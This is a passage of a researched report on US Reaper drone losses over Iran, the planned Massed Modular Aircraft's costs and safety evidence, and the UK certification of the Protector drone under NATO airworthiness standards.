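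General Atomics argued that the Air Force had an immediate shortage and that only an aircraft already in production could fix it. Its spokesman, C. Mark Brinkley, said the MQ-9B "can be delivered today, not someday" and that he couldn't debate "paper airplanes". He said the production line was "hot", with 100 aircraft on order from ten countries. The company also said it had argued against closing the MQ-9A line, The Washington Times reported. General Atomics stood to gain from the sale, but it was right that every alternative would take years.

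Lieutenant General Christopher Niemi, the Air Force's chief modernization officer, answered on 3 September. He called it a misconception that the service could "walk down there with a big fat check" and have 100 MQ-9Bs that year, according to Breaking Defense's *After 'concerning' losses, Air Force pushes to replace Reaper faster* (2026). He said he was "not going to buy a whole lot" of them because of the budget and other limits. Janes reported that he conceded there were few good ways to replace the lost aircraft immediately and preferred to wait for a new type, the Massed Modular Aircraft. He hoped to pay about $10 million for it before sensors and weapons.

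Brinkley's and Niemi's claims are largely compatible, since Brinkley never promised 100 aircraft in a year and Niemi did not say that a small order was impossible. The company's full order book supports both of them, since it shows that the factory is running and that foreign customers are ahead in the queue. Niemi's stronger point was about cost. Replacing 45 Reapers with fully equipped MQ-9Bs would cost about $1.35 billion, and the published differences in size, payload and range give little reason to think that the new aircraft would survive longer over Iran. Their range might still let crews operate from airfields that are harder for Iran to hit.

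The Senate Armed Services Committee agreed with the company that the matter was urgent but did not require the Air Force to buy the company's aircraft. In June it approved a version of the fiscal 2027 defence policy bill that would limit further Reaper retirements. The bill would also require the service to field at least 45 more MQ-9s by the start of fiscal 2029, according to Defense Daily. That would bring the fleet back to about 180 if no more were lost in the meantime, still short of the 189 floor. Two days before the vote, Wilsbach had said the Air Force was "not in a crisis".

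### The Reaper's automation and what it could have prevented

The Air Force tried automatic take-off and landing by satellite in Nevada, then took the system overseas. On 21 August 2023, four Reapers in Kuwait flew their wing's first full cycle of assigned missions with satellite launch and recovery, according to a photograph caption that Trevithick and Altman reprinted. Defense Daily noted that US and Polish officers watched a test of the equipment at an air base in Poland nine days later.

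In 2020 General Atomics also flew a Reaper with Agile Condor, a pod whose computer can pick out objects of interest in the sensor data. Normally the aircraft sends its video to the ground, where people search it. If the onboard computer searches the video first, the aircraft can send only the parts that seem important, which helps when the link is weak or jammed.

These additions automated flying and some of the looking, but left the lost-link route and the decision to fire with the crew.

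Automation can prevent some crashes. On 11 February 2024 a launch crew in Africa crashed a $25.8 million Reaper just beyond the end of the runway during take-off, and investigators blamed pilot error, according to Air Combat Command's *Pilot error leads to MQ-9A crash*. Automatic take-off removes much of the opportunity for such mistakes, although the crash at Kanoya showed that it can create new opportunities for error when control passes back to a person. It would not have prevented the crashes caused by the lost propeller and the chafed wire.

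Better autonomy is more likely to have prevented the crashes that followed link failures than the other wartime losses. A Reaper that loses its link should fly its stored route home, so a crash means something else also went wrong. Perhaps the route was out of date, or the aircraft also lost satellite navigation. Software that could plan a new route and find its position without satellites might have saved some of these aircraft, as might a link that was harder to jam. Officials have not published enough about the crashes to show which would have helped more. Flying home without a link also requires much less autonomy than continuing the mission. A Reaper that chose and attacked new targets without a link would be an autonomous weapon system under US policy.

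Flight software does not directly protect a parked aircraft. Launching and landing Reapers by satellite link could help indirectly, because airfields would no longer need their own launch crews and the Air Force could spread the aircraft over more sites. The Reapers would still need mechanics, fuel and weapons at each site, and Iran could still find them.

The remaining losses are shootdowns, probably the largest group. Sandboxx's *Air Force wants to replace the MQ-9 Reaper with drone swarms* cites signal delay as one reason the aircraft is easy to hit, since a crew thousands of miles away reacts late. Onboard software would react sooner, but at 200 knots a Reaper moves only about 120 metres in the 1.2 seconds a command takes to arrive. The extra time would be more useful if the aircraft had a sensor to detect the missile and a decoy or jammer to use against it. In 2021, the Mitchell Institute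 urged the Pentagon to pay for self-protection equipment.

Software could also have planned routes around known missile batteries, and might have saved aircraft that strayed into range by mistake or met a launcher that had just moved. But commanders were deliberately sending Reapers deep into Iran to wait over mobile launchers, often for hours. Even with better software, a Reaper on that mission would have had to fly slowly within range of Iranian missiles.

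## The Massed Modular Aircraft: a replacement cheap enough to lose

The Air Force wants to replace the Reaper with the Massed Modular Aircraft (MMA), a long-range drone that will probably have a propeller and may be no harder to shoot down than the Reaper. The Air Force hopes to pay about $10 million for each one, not including sensors and weapons, so that it can buy hundreds and keep fighting after losing some. In early December 2026, it had seven companies working on competing designs.

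### From a market survey to seven contracts

The Air Force shelved MQ-X, an earlier programme to replace the Reaper, in 2012, and a 2020 survey of industry about a replacement led to no purchase, Air Force Times reported. On 14 April 2026, six weeks into the war with Iran, the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center issued another survey, *Request for Information (RFI)* (2026), about an "attritable" surveillance aircraft. The survey suggested a range of up to 1,500 kilometres and 20 hours in the air, according to UAS Vision. It defined attritable as able to perform 100 missions at a low to medium purchase price.

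The Air Force approved a requirements document on 11 May, and Niemi told senators about it the next day. On 7 July the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that buys technology from commercial companies, opened a competition and gave bidders 16 days to respond. DIU chose a contract type exempt from many purchasing rules. A company whose prototype succeeds can receive a production contract without competing again, according to Breaking Defense's *DIU seeks cheaper drones to carry out Reaper missions* (2026).

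The original plan was to fly a full-scale prototype within 21 months of a contract and have 20 aircraft ready for missions in fiscal 2031. As Reaper losses mounted, Air Force Secretary Troy Meink ordered officials to go faster. The 2031 target could be met about two years early, according to Military Times' *US Air Force speeds Reaper successor timeline after Iran losses* (2026). Accounts of a 3 September briefing differ on the schedule. Breaking Defense quoted Major General Joseph Kunkel, DIU's military deputy, as aiming for a prototype within a year and large-scale fielding within three. But McDonald (2026), in *USAF moves to accelerate massed modular aircraft development*, reported him saying that a prototype alone could take roughly three years.

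The planned fleet also grew. Niemi said on 3 September that the Air Force would field at least 180 MMAs. Eleven days later, Meink said it was on track for 100 by 2029 and 500 by 2032. He also set a target of 500 by 2032 for the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a jet drone meant to fly alongside crewed fighters, so the two programmes' targets are easy to confuse. The headline of DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026) refers to the CCA target, while *Air Force Plans 500 Autonomous Fighters By 2032* (Ryan, 2026) reported the target of 500 for both programmes. The target of 100 by 2029 is for the MMA alone.

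The Air Force announced the contracts on 5 December, according to Targeted News Service. Two of the seven companies, General Atomics and Anduril Industries, already build the CCA. The others are Swarm Aero, Shield AI, Otto Aerospace, Grid Aero and Chaos Industries. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, DIU usher MMA competition along with 7 new awards* (2026) reported that DIU has set aside $150 million for prototypes. An equal split would give each company about $21 million, roughly the target price of two bare aircraft, so the companies will probably have to spend their own money or DIU will have to drop some of them.

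DIU plans to review the conceptual designs in early 2027 and fly prototypes in late 2028. Those flights would come at least 21 months after the contracts, so Meink's order has not brought the first flight forward, and the time must be saved after it. The original plan left about two years or more between the first flight and the first 20 operational aircraft, while the new one leaves little more than a year to deliver 100. The Air Force also plans to request money to buy the aircraft in fiscal 2028, which ends in September 2028, so it will probably have to ask Congress before a prototype has flown. If flight tests reveal a serious fault, the factories may already be building aircraft with that fault.

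The Air Force may also run short of money for the MQ-9A Reaper before the MMA arrives. It plans to spend $1.56 billion in fiscal 2027 to keep its 56 combat lines going, but its long-term plans include no money for the aircraft after that, UAS Vision reported. The service says it has no plans to retire any Reapers, so it will presumably have to add funding.

### What the aircraft has to do

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Massed Modular Aircraft* (2026), the notice that opened the competition, puts four requirements first. The aircraft should be cheap to own and quick to manufacture. It should carry at least 2,800 pounds. It should fly missions 2,300 nautical miles from its base without refuelling, and 8,000 nautical miles one way when moving to another region. It should accept new equipment and software easily, through a reference architecture like the one for the CCA. Many of these targets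 are negotiable.

By the figures in Peck (2026), *Pentagon to explore cheaper replacements for the MQ-9 Reaper*, the aircraft would carry 1,000 pounds less than a Reaper but fly much farther. Its range of 8,000 nautical miles is also much greater than the 1,500 kilometres (about 810 nautical miles) in the April survey, whose figures Air Force Times took to mean a smaller and simpler aircraft than the Reaper. Flying 8,000 nautical miles takes a lot of fuel and a big wing to lift it, which makes a price of $10 million harder to achieve.

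Niemi thinks the price is possible because the airframe needs no new technology. He said that what makes the Reaper special "has nothing to do with the aircraft itself", since its speed, altitude and range all come from decades-old technology. He expects the MMA to have a long, narrow wing and probably a turboprop engine. This is a good argument about the airframe, but it implies that much of the Reaper's value is in its sensors and communications, which the $10 million target excludes. An Air Force spokesperson said the target did "not refer to total missionized costs", according to Defense One's *After heavy Reaper drone loses in Iran, Air Force accelerates affordable future* (2026).

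Most of the autonomy in the notice is for flight. The aircraft should be able to taxi, take off, land and divert to another airfield when its main link is badly degraded or gone. DIU also wants one operator to control several aircraft, and Niemi wants that operator to use a mouse and keyboard and to be able to fly every company's design. The notice includes no request for an aircraft that selects its own targets, and it does not specify who would approve a strike when one operator is watching several aircraft.

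General Atomics is offering a new design called Wildfire. According to Defense One, the company has reportedly advertised a one-way range of 10,000 nautical miles and room for four long-range anti-ship missiles. General Atomics says it can deliver Wildfire "years earlier" than the programme requires.

### What each mission costs in lost aircraft

The expected hardware loss on a mission is the chance of losing the aircraft multiplied by the value of the airframe and its sensors. At an illustrative 1 per cent chance, that is $400,000 for a $40 million Reaper, $100,000 for a $10 million MMA without sensors, and $200,000 for the same aircraft carrying $10 million of sensors. The real risk over Iran is unknown.

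| Chance of loss per mission | Average missions per loss | Reaper, $40 million | Bare MMA, $10 million | MMA with sensors, $20 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | $40,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| 1% | 100 | $400,000 | $100,000 | $200,000 |
| 5% | 20 | $2 million | $500,000 | $1 million |

The April survey's definition of attritable, 100 missions, matches the 1 per cent row, but other buyers use the word for aircraft with much shorter lives. A contract notice for small bomber drones, *Purpose Built Attritable Systems (PBAS) Bomber Family of Systems Expansion*, calls for about 20 successful missions, which matches the 5 per cent row.

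But an aircraft built to last 100 missions will average fewer than 100 if the enemy is shooting at it. If each mission carries a 1 per cent risk of loss, the aircraft has about a 37 per cent chance (0.99^100) of surviving all 100. If the Air Force scraps the survivors after 100 missions, the average aircraft flies about 63, and a $10 million airframe costs about $158,000 a mission instead of $100,000.

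Modular sensors reduce the cost per mission. If mechanics can move the sensors from a worn-out aircraft to a new one, the Air Force loses them only when it loses the aircraft, so $10 million of sensors adds $100,000 a mission. If the sensors are built in and scrapped with the aircraft, they add $158,000. With sensors included, the total is about $258,000 a mission if they are removable and $315,000 if they are built in, so the gap with the Reaper's $400,000 is smaller.

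In peacetime, the MMA could cost more per mission than the Reaper. With no losses, an MMA that wears out after 100 missions uses up $100,000 of airframe on each one, while a $40 million Reaper that lasts 1,000 missions uses up $40,000. Niemi has suggested buying aircraft with shorter lives so that the Air Force can skip decades of expensive overhauls and upgrades, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force moves to accelerate effort to replace MQ-9 Reaper* (2026). Those savings might make up the difference, but he has not yet set a service life, which the companies will study along with flight hours and total cost.

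The comparison also assumes that the enemy shoots down both types equally often. An MMA with sensors is worth half as much as a Reaper in this example, so its advantage disappears if the Air Force loses it twice as often.

### Which safety evidence a short life changes

A commander who accepts the loss of an attritable aircraft accepts that the enemy may destroy it. The Air Force can reasonably ask for less safety evidence on a cheap aircraft where that evidence mainly protects its investment. A low price doesn't justify asking for less of the evidence that protects people.

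The clearest saving is in proving that the structure will last. One hundred missions of 20 hours each come to 2,000 flight hours. Engineers commonly load a test airframe for at least two simulated lifetimes to find where cracks form, which means 4,000 hours of simulated flying for a 2,000-hour aircraft and 40,000 for a 20,000-hour one. The Air Force could also do without much of the evidence on corrosion and engine overhauls, and accept sensors that fail more often if a failure only spoils the mission.

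The MMA needs as much evidence as a more expensive aircraft that it won't fall on someone. In peacetime, the Air Force lost about 1 per cent of its Reapers a year. A 1 per cent risk of loss on every mission may be tolerable over an enemy's missile batteries, but an aircraft that crashed by itself that often would be far too dangerous to fly near a town. A bigger fleet also has more accidents. If 500 MMAs each fly as many hours as one of today's 135 Reapers, and crash at the same rate per hour, there will be nearly four times as many crashes.

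An air force can accept a higher crash rate if it keeps the aircraft over the sea or a desert. That is harder with an aircraft that must fly itself 8,000 nautical miles to a war, because it will have to cross busy airspace and land at airfields near people. The Air Force could send the aircraft by ship instead, but it would lose much of the benefit of the aircraft's range. DIU's notice specifies no maximum crash rate or airworthiness standard.

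Software also needs strong evidence because a fault is present in every aircraft that runs the same code. Buying more aircraft can make up for losses to missiles, but not for a fault they all share. In April 2026 a General Atomics YFQ-42A, a CCA prototype, crashed shortly after take-off in California. The Air Force could absorb that loss, but according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*, the type did not fly again for about six weeks, until it had a software fix. Niemi wants several MMA designs in production, which could keep one fault from grounding the whole fleet if the designs ran different flight software.

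DIU does ask for software verification based on formal methods, which use mathematical proofs to show that a program meets its specification for every input the specification covers, including inputs no tester would think to try. These proofs can't show that the specification is right. The Reaper at Kanoya crashed even though its lost-link software worked as designed.

The requirements for evidence about weapon release are just as hard to relax, because a missile that launches by accident or goes to the wrong target is as deadly from a cheap aircraft as from an expensive one. The Pentagon's Drone Dominance Program, which buys very small drones in bulk, still sends their warheads and arming devices through a joint weapon-safety review, and it warns companies that its help does not guarantee approval.

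Accepting losses also means accepting that the enemy will recover some aircraft, as wreckage or nearly intact. US forces destroyed the Reaper that made a forced landing in 2025, but they won't always be able to do that deep inside a defended country. A captured aircraft could reveal how well its cameras work, which frequencies its radios use, and how its software reacts to jamming or a lost link. The enemy could use that to predict what the next aircraft will do. Software shared between companies makes this worse, because a weakness found in one company's aircraft may exist in another's.

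Designers can limit the damage by encrypting stored data, erasing the keys when the aircraft goes down, and loading only what a mission requires. Commanders can also choose not to fit the best sensors. Niemi said in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force shapes requirements for a new era of uncrewed airpower* that modular designs let the service "modify platforms consistent with mission risk". An MMA might carry a plain camera on a dangerous mission and an expensive radar on an offshore one. This saves money and protects secrets, but the most dangerous missions may also have the greatest need for good sensors.

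### Numbers or survivability

DIU says commanders must now either keep an expensive aircraft out of range, where it is less useful, or send it in and lose it. It argues that with many cheaper aircraft, they could keep some over the enemy all the time, and the enemy would "burn through expensive anti-aircraft missiles" faster than it could replace them.

MMAs may cost too much to exhaust an enemy's supply of interceptors. Peck draws a comparison with the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where defenders ran out of interceptors before attackers ran out of drones, but he also points out that large drone swarms usually consist of small, cheap aircraft. If a defender needs two $1 million missiles to shoot down a $20 million MMA, the missiles cost a tenth as much as the aircraft. In its notice, DIU attributes the Reaper's troubles to "increasingly low-cost" air defences. A country with few missiles and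 no way to make more could still run out, but China is unlikely to be in that position.

The better argument for the Massed Modular Aircraft is that the Air Force could replace the ones it loses. In 2026 it had no good way to replace lost Reapers. If the new aircraft were in steady production at a third or half of the Reaper's price, commanders could take risks without wondering whether each aircraft was one of the last.

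How survivable the aircraft should be is a key question for the programme, Aviation Today reported in July, and Niemi has said the Air Force is deliberately giving up some survivability to save money. The loss formula gives a rough test: protection pays for itself if it reduces the chance of loss by a larger proportion than it raises the price. If a $1 million jammer cut a $20 million aircraft's chance of loss by a quarter, the expected loss would fall from $200,000 to about $158,000 a mission, even though the aircraft would then cost $21 million. Stealth that halved the chance of loss but tripled the price would fail the test. Cheap self-protection therefore seems worth having even on an attritable aircraft, but DIU's notice does not list it among the desired attributes.

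Sensors may make the MMA too expensive to lose. With $10 million of them, it costs as much as the Air Force hopes to pay for a bare CCA. Meink suggested in June that the CCA would not be in the attritable price range, according to Aviation Today. Commanders might hesitate to risk a $20 million aircraft, especially if good sensors take longer to replace than airframes.

Production could also fall behind losses. Suppose 100 aircraft each fly every second day, with a 1 per cent risk of loss on each mission. They would fly 50 missions a day and lose about 180 aircraft a year, as many as Niemi's minimum fleet. Going from 100 aircraft at the end of 2029 to 500 at the end of 2032 would take about 133 a year, so in this example a long war would use up aircraft faster than the planned rate could replace them. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, who helps run Air Force purchasing, has said that companies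 must design the aircraft so that they can increase production quickly. That would also require spare capacity at the firms that make engines and sensors, which somebody has to pay for in peacetime.

DIU wants the MMA to use runways of 6,000 feet or less, including roughly prepared ones, so the Air Force could spread the aircraft over many airfields or keep them far from enemy missiles. But at 200 knots, the minimum speed in the notice, an aircraft would take eleven and a half hours to reach a target 2,300 nautical miles away. The round trip would use up 23 hours of its short service life, and the Air Force would need several aircraft in the air to keep one over the target.

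If one operator flew several aircraft, the fleet would need fewer pilots, but it would still need people to watch the video, load the weapons and repair the engines. In October 2026 the Air Force was still in the early stages of planning how to maintain the CCA (Harper 2026, *Air Force starting to game out sustainment framework for CCA drones*), even though the aircraft was already in production.

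## Protector and Eurodrone: certifying large drones for civil airspace

The US Air Force wants the Massed Modular Aircraft to be cheap enough to lose, whereas the Royal Air Force wanted to replace its Reapers with a drone that a regulator would trust over British towns and among airliners. It ordered 16 Protector RG1s, the British version of the MQ-9B. On 29 April 2025 the UK's Military Aviation Authority gave the Protector a military type certificate, which lets it fly without geographic restrictions, according to *UK Certifies Protector As First of Its Kind Remotely Piloted Aircraft* (2025), an announcement by the manufacturer, General Atomics Aeronautical Systems (GA-ASI). Germany, France, Italy and Spain want the same freedom for the Eurodrone, a much heavier aircraft with two engines.

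### Why the Reaper stayed in segregated airspace

Large military drones in Britain, including the Reaper, could fly only in segregated airspace, which air traffic controllers keep clear of other aircraft (*RAF's new armed drone given approval to fly freely over UK*, 2025, by Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones). The RAF controlled its Reapers from ground stations at RAF Waddington in Lincolnshire, but every known mission took off from a base overseas.

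One reason was the risk of collision. The rules of the air assume that a pilot can look out of the window and steer away from another aircraft, but a Reaper's crew has only cameras and a data link that may fail. The other was the risk to people on the ground. General Atomics had designed the Reaper for war zones and had not shown that it met the standards regulators apply to aircraft flying over towns.

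Certifying the existing Reaper would have been difficult. The main code for large military drones, NATO's *STANAG 4671*, excludes any aircraft that needs a pilot to work a stick, pedals and throttles in normal operation. A Reaper that a launch crew lands by hand would probably be excluded. General Atomics instead began work on the MQ-9B in January 2014, with the NATO standard as a design goal. *Defense News* reported the Protector's first flight in September 2020 (Chuter, 2020, *Britain's new Protector drone completes maiden flight*).

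### How often NATO lets a drone fail

NATO adapted the standard from European civil rules for small aeroplanes. It applies to fixed-wing drones weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms that regularly fly outside segregated airspace.

The civil rules treat any crash as catastrophic because it is likely to kill the people on board. A drone carries nobody, so NATO had to redefine the word. Under its definition, a failure is catastrophic if it could lead to an uncontrolled flight or crash that might kill someone on the ground. If the crew can still steer the drone to a forced landing where nobody is likely to die, the failure is only "hazardous", even if it destroys the aircraft. A failure is "major" if it leads to an emergency landing at a site chosen in advance, where nobody is likely to suffer serious injury.

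NATO requires more severe failures to be rarer. Catastrophic failures must be "extremely improbable", its rarest band, which means less than once in a million flight hours. As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, so designers must duplicate any part whose loss would make the aircraft uncontrollable. They can make exceptions for some mechanical parts if they show that failure is extremely improbable.

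The limit of 10^-6 applies to each type of failure separately. If ten different failures could each bring the aircraft down once in a million hours, the total risk is one crash in 100,000 hours, or 10^-5. If a manufacturer cannot meet the individual limits with current technology, NATO lets it show instead that all catastrophic failures together happen no more than once in 100,000 hours and that it used well-proven methods.

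These numbers come from the first edition of the standard. The Military Aviation Authority judged the Protector against the second edition, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the target the aircraft had to meet.

If each of the 16 Protectors flies 1,000 hours a year, the fleet flies 16,000 hours. At the combined limit, the expected number of catastrophic failures is then 16,000 × 10^-5 = 0.16 a year, or about one every six years. The RAF has not published how much it plans to fly the aircraft, so the table gives three possible figures.

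| Hours per aircraft per year | Fleet hours per year | Expected catastrophic failures per year | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 8,000 | 0.08 | 12.5 years |
| 1,000 | 16,000 | 0.16 | 6.3 years |
| 2,000 | 32,000 | 0.32 | 3.1 years |

If each Protector flew 1,000 hours a year, the RAF would lose 1 per cent of its fleet annually to such failures. The US Air Force lost about the same share of its Reapers in peacetime, which makes the Protector's rate surprising, since safety is its selling point.

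The estimated loss rate per flight hour is also similar. If each of the US Air Force's 56 combat lines kept one Reaper airborne around the clock, together they flew about 490,000 hours a year. Three or four losses a year would then be roughly 0.7 per 100,000 hours, or 1.4 if the aircraft were airborne only half the time.

But the two figures are not directly comparable, because the Reaper figure counts aircraft lost for any reason, including pilot error, while the NATO limit covers only technical failures that could kill someone. The RAF should therefore expect to lose Protectors to forced landings and crew mistakes on top of the losses the limit covers. The limit is also a maximum, and General Atomics may have achieved a much lower rate. The certificate's main advantage is that somebody has examined the design and calculated how it might fail, whereas the Reaper's rate became known only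 after aircraft had crashed.

The danger to the public also depends on where the aircraft comes down. Suppose a crash endangers everyone within an area of 1,000 square metres. That is an average of 0.05 people in countryside with 50 people per square kilometre, and five in a city with 5,000. NATO's limit is the same for both. An air force that kept its drones over the sea could accept a much higher failure rate for the same risk to the public, but the RAF wanted to be free to fly anywhere.

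Civil regulators use the same scale but can set much stricter limits. *Equipment, systems, and installations* (2015), from the European Union's aviation regulator, EASA, also required that catastrophic failures be extremely improbable and never result from a single failure. In 2024 EASA consulted on limits as low as 10^-8 per hour for the riskiest class of drone operation, a hundred times stricter than NATO's 10^-6. Several respondents questioned the reasoning behind such strict limits and were concerned that the numbers were arbitrary. Their concern was reasonable, because there is no natural threshold. Regulators have mostly borrowed their numbers from crewed aircraft.

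### From design to certificate

The Military Aviation Authority regulates British military flying. The Ministry of Defence set it up in 2010, after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft and the 14 people aboard. The authority is part of the ministry but independent of the people who buy and fly its aircraft.

Under a process like the one NATO describes, the regulator and the manufacturer first agree on a certification basis, the list of requirements the design must meet. The regulator can add special conditions for anything unusual. The manufacturer then shows by test or analysis that the aircraft meets each requirement and condition, and the regulator decides whether the evidence is good enough. In Britain a serving officer, the type airworthiness authority, then holds the certificate. For the Protector, that officer is Group Captain Neil Venables of Defence Equipment & Support,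 the ministry's purchasing organisation.

General Atomics produced more than 140,000 pages of technical data. It used three aircraft for flight tests and loaded another airframe on the ground to the greatest forces the design had to withstand. It also tested for bird strikes and hail. A fatigue test simulated 120,000 flight hours, three times the design life of 40,000. The design life is 20 times as long as that of a Massed Modular Aircraft built for 100 missions of 20 hours.

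Lightning and ice need special attention on a drone. Ice on the wing adds weight and disrupts the airflow. A pilot on board may see it forming, but a remote crew can't, so NATO requires that any crew that has to monitor the aircraft's surfaces be able to do so in all conditions. NATO's guidance also warns that ice breaking off the wings can hit a propeller mounted at the back, as the Protector's is. Ice protection is optional under NATO's standard, but a manufacturer seeking approval for it must show by analysis and test that the aircraft can fly safely in icing conditions. General Atomics fitted the MQ-9B with anti-icing equipment and with protection against lightning and fire.

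Regulators assess software by how carefully developers wrote and tested it, because it doesn't wear out and fail at a measurable rate as a pump does. A programming error produces the same fault every time the same situation arises. The usual civil standard, DO-178, has five levels, from A for software whose failure would be most dangerous to E for software with no effect on safety. NATO asks for level B where a single software error could be catastrophic. If two or more independent and dissimilar programs share the job, each can meet level C, though the system as a whole must still meet level B.

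At level B, developers must trace every requirement to the code that carries it out and to a test that checks it. Their tests must also exercise both outcomes of every decision in the program. An airliner's most critical software must meet level A, which adds stricter tests of how the conditions within each decision combine. The Protector's flight software can therefore meet NATO's standard with somewhat weaker evidence than an airliner's would need. General Atomics says it developed all the flight-critical software to the latest version of DO-178 and the electronics to a companion standard.

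The company also keeps the mission software, such as the programs that run the sensors, strictly separate from the software that flies the aircraft. A fault in a camera program should therefore not affect the controls. The separation should also make the aircraft easier to update, since engineers can change the mission software without proving again that the flight software is safe, as long as the two stay separate.

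NATO's rules for a lost link are similar to what a Reaper already does, but more demanding. The aircraft must store a route and keep trying to reconnect by itself, while the control station must predict the aircraft's position and show it to the crew. The aircraft must also have an emergency recovery capability, such as flying to a site where it is unlikely to kill anyone. Destroying it in flight does not count. When one control station hands over to another, the first may not disconnect until the second has acknowledged the connection. Designers must also make clear which link has control. After the Kanoya crash, more rules about changes of control seem worth having.

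In the standard, "autonomous" has a different meaning than it does in arguments about weapons. NATO calls a predefined process automatic if the crew starts it and autonomous if the aircraft can start it without them. Flying a stored route home after a lost link is autonomous in this sense, though the aircraft makes very few decisions.

### Detecting and avoiding other aircraft

The certificate deals mainly with the risk that the aircraft will fail, but a working aircraft can still hit another one. Equipment that takes over the pilot's job of watching for other aircraft is usually called "detect and avoid". The NATO standard does not specify what this equipment must do, only that any such equipment must work reliably and not endanger the aircraft.

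This matters less in controlled airspace, where controllers keep aircraft apart and the aircraft carry transponders, radios that broadcast their identity and height. A drone that follows instructions promptly fits in fairly well there. Lower down, in uncontrolled airspace, a glider or small private plane may have no transponder and may not be in radio contact with anyone. General Atomics has developed a system for the MQ-9B that combines a transponder-based collision warning with a radar in the nose to find aircraft that transmit nothing.

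Australia's military aviation regulator, DASA, warns in *Certified Category UAS* that existing collision-avoidance systems may be designed for a certain kind of aircraft and may not work well on a drone. An airliner's system, for example, may call for a climb rate that a slow propeller drone can't reach. The drone may also need to begin turning before its crew has approved the manoeuvre, because of the delay on the satellite link. DASA had not yet set its own design requirements for detect-and-avoid equipment, and asked anyone who needed it to propose some.

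A type certificate therefore does not by itself allow a drone to fly in all airspace. *The Aviationist*, an aviation news site, followed two Protector flights on public tracking websites on 7 and 8 May 2025. On the second, the aircraft flew to RAF Marham in Norfolk at 21,000 feet, an altitude it would normally share with airliners, but controllers kept other traffic well clear. The Aviationist's *Protector RG1 Completes UK Certification Enabling Flights Outside of Restricted Airspace* (2025) suggests that the aircraft was still waiting for its final certification, but the certificate was nine days old by then. More likely, the RAF still had to approve how its crews would use the aircraft, which in Britain takes a separate document called a release to service.

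### What the certificate does not cover

NATO's airworthiness standard does not cover carrying or releasing weapons. The Protector's certificate therefore shows that the aircraft is safe to fly, but not what its bombs would do to people near a target. Legal review is separate, and the crew and their commanders decide whether to attack, as on the Reaper. How far software may help them choose a target is a matter for the UK's policy on military AI.

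An air force has to supply its own safety rules for weapons, and this is harder when nobody is on board. DASA, the Australian regulator, points out that a pilot on board might see or feel that a bomb had failed to drop, or had dropped without a command, but a remote crew depends on information sent over the data link. A message corrupted by the link might also arm a weapon by mistake. DASA wants designers to consider extra interlocks and a safe state that weapons enter automatically when the link is lost.

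The NATO standard also excludes "non-deterministic flight", which it defines as flight whose path nobody has determined in advance or in which the crew cannot predict the aircraft's actions. This rules out most of what people mean by AI pilots. A trained neural network may be mathematically deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input, but the crew may still be unable to predict what it will do. It would also be hard to trace each of its actions to a written requirement, as DO-178 expects. An air force that wanted a learning program to fly a certified drone would need another kind of evidence, and testing alone can't easily show that a failure is as rare as one in a million hours. A program that only sorts images for the crew might be easier to approve, because it can run on the mission side of the barrier.

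NATO's airworthiness code also does not cover crew training, the security of the control station or deliberate interference with the data link. NATO expects each country's authorities to deal with these separately. The omissions are reasonable for an airworthiness code, but crew mistakes and failed links contributed to several of the Reaper crashes.

In about 2021 the Australian regulator wrote that designers and military authorities had not yet used the NATO standard much and that it "lacks a proven safety record". The regulator accepted the standard anyway, because experts had reviewed it for years and it was based on sound civil rules. General Atomics says it was the first maker of large drones to earn a certificate by complying rigorously with the standard, which makes the Protector the standard's first real test.

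### Protector in service

The RAF announced on 16 June 2025 that the Protector had entered service. At the time, the RAF had ten Reapers and had ordered 16 Protectors, each with a wingspan of 24 metres and an endurance of more than 30 hours (Felstead, 2025, *Protector RG1 UAV has officially entered RAF service*). The manufacturer had delivered ten Protectors, of which four were in the UK and six were on trials in the United States. The RAF expected to have all 16 by the end of 2025.

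By November 2026, nine Protectors had reached Waddington, two more were due by the end of the year and the last would come in 2027, according to Shephard's *RAF Protector fleet grows as UK maritime surveillance role takes shape*. The 2025 count of ten delivered aircraft was higher because it included some that stayed in America for tests, while the later figure covers only those at Waddington.

The RAF retired the Reaper by early October 2025, before the Protector could do everything the older aircraft did. Protectors began flying from RAF Akrotiri in Cyprus in the second half of 2025, and after some local flights they joined Operation Shader, the British campaign against Islamic State. Official photographs taken in April 2026 show one with a Paveway IV guided bomb under its wing (Greet, 2026, *New Images Show RAF Protector RG1 Operating from Akrotiri*). But General Atomics did not finish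 the qualification tests for that bomb and for the Brimstone 3 missile until 18 June 2026.

*Protector RG1 Completes UK Weapons Qualification Testing* (Greet, 2026) reports that the RAF may have cleared the bomb early as an urgent requirement because the Reaper had already been retired. If so, the RAF used a certified aircraft with a weapon that was still being tested. This would not have breached the type certificate, since weapons are approved separately, but it would show how an air force under pressure may treat the aircraft and its weapons differently. The public record doesn't show whether Protectors carried weapons between the Reaper's retirement and April 2026.

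The most useful result of certification came in June 2026. A Protector flew more than 2,000 nautical miles from Waddington to Akrotiri in about 13.5 hours, crossing the civil airspace of France, Italy, Malta and Greece, according to sUAS News' *RAF Protector Makes First European Transit* (2026). Reapers had needed restricted routes or another way to reach the war. The RAF's first Protector had arrived at Waddington in a cargo plane in 2023.

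That flight took place more than 13 months after the certificate. A British certificate binds only Britain, and each country on the route decides which military aircraft may enter its airspace. NATO's standard is supposed to make this easier. If one member certifies a drone against it, others that have ratified it should offer "streamlined approval". They may still have questions about matters the standard leaves out, such as detect and avoid.

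Protectors supported the Royal Navy as it tracked Russian ships around Britain in the autumn of 2026, the type's first operational use in UK airspace (Chapman, 2026, *Royal Navy tracks Russian warships as RAF Protector marks debut*). The Ministry of Defence has also said that Protectors could help with counter-terrorism, and with search and rescue for the coastguard.

This domestic role is one of Drone Wars' concerns. When the regulator issued the certificate, the group pointed out that large military drones "continue to tumble out of the skies" for many reasons. It also complained that the government was becoming more secretive about its drone operations and was vague about when the Protector would enter service.

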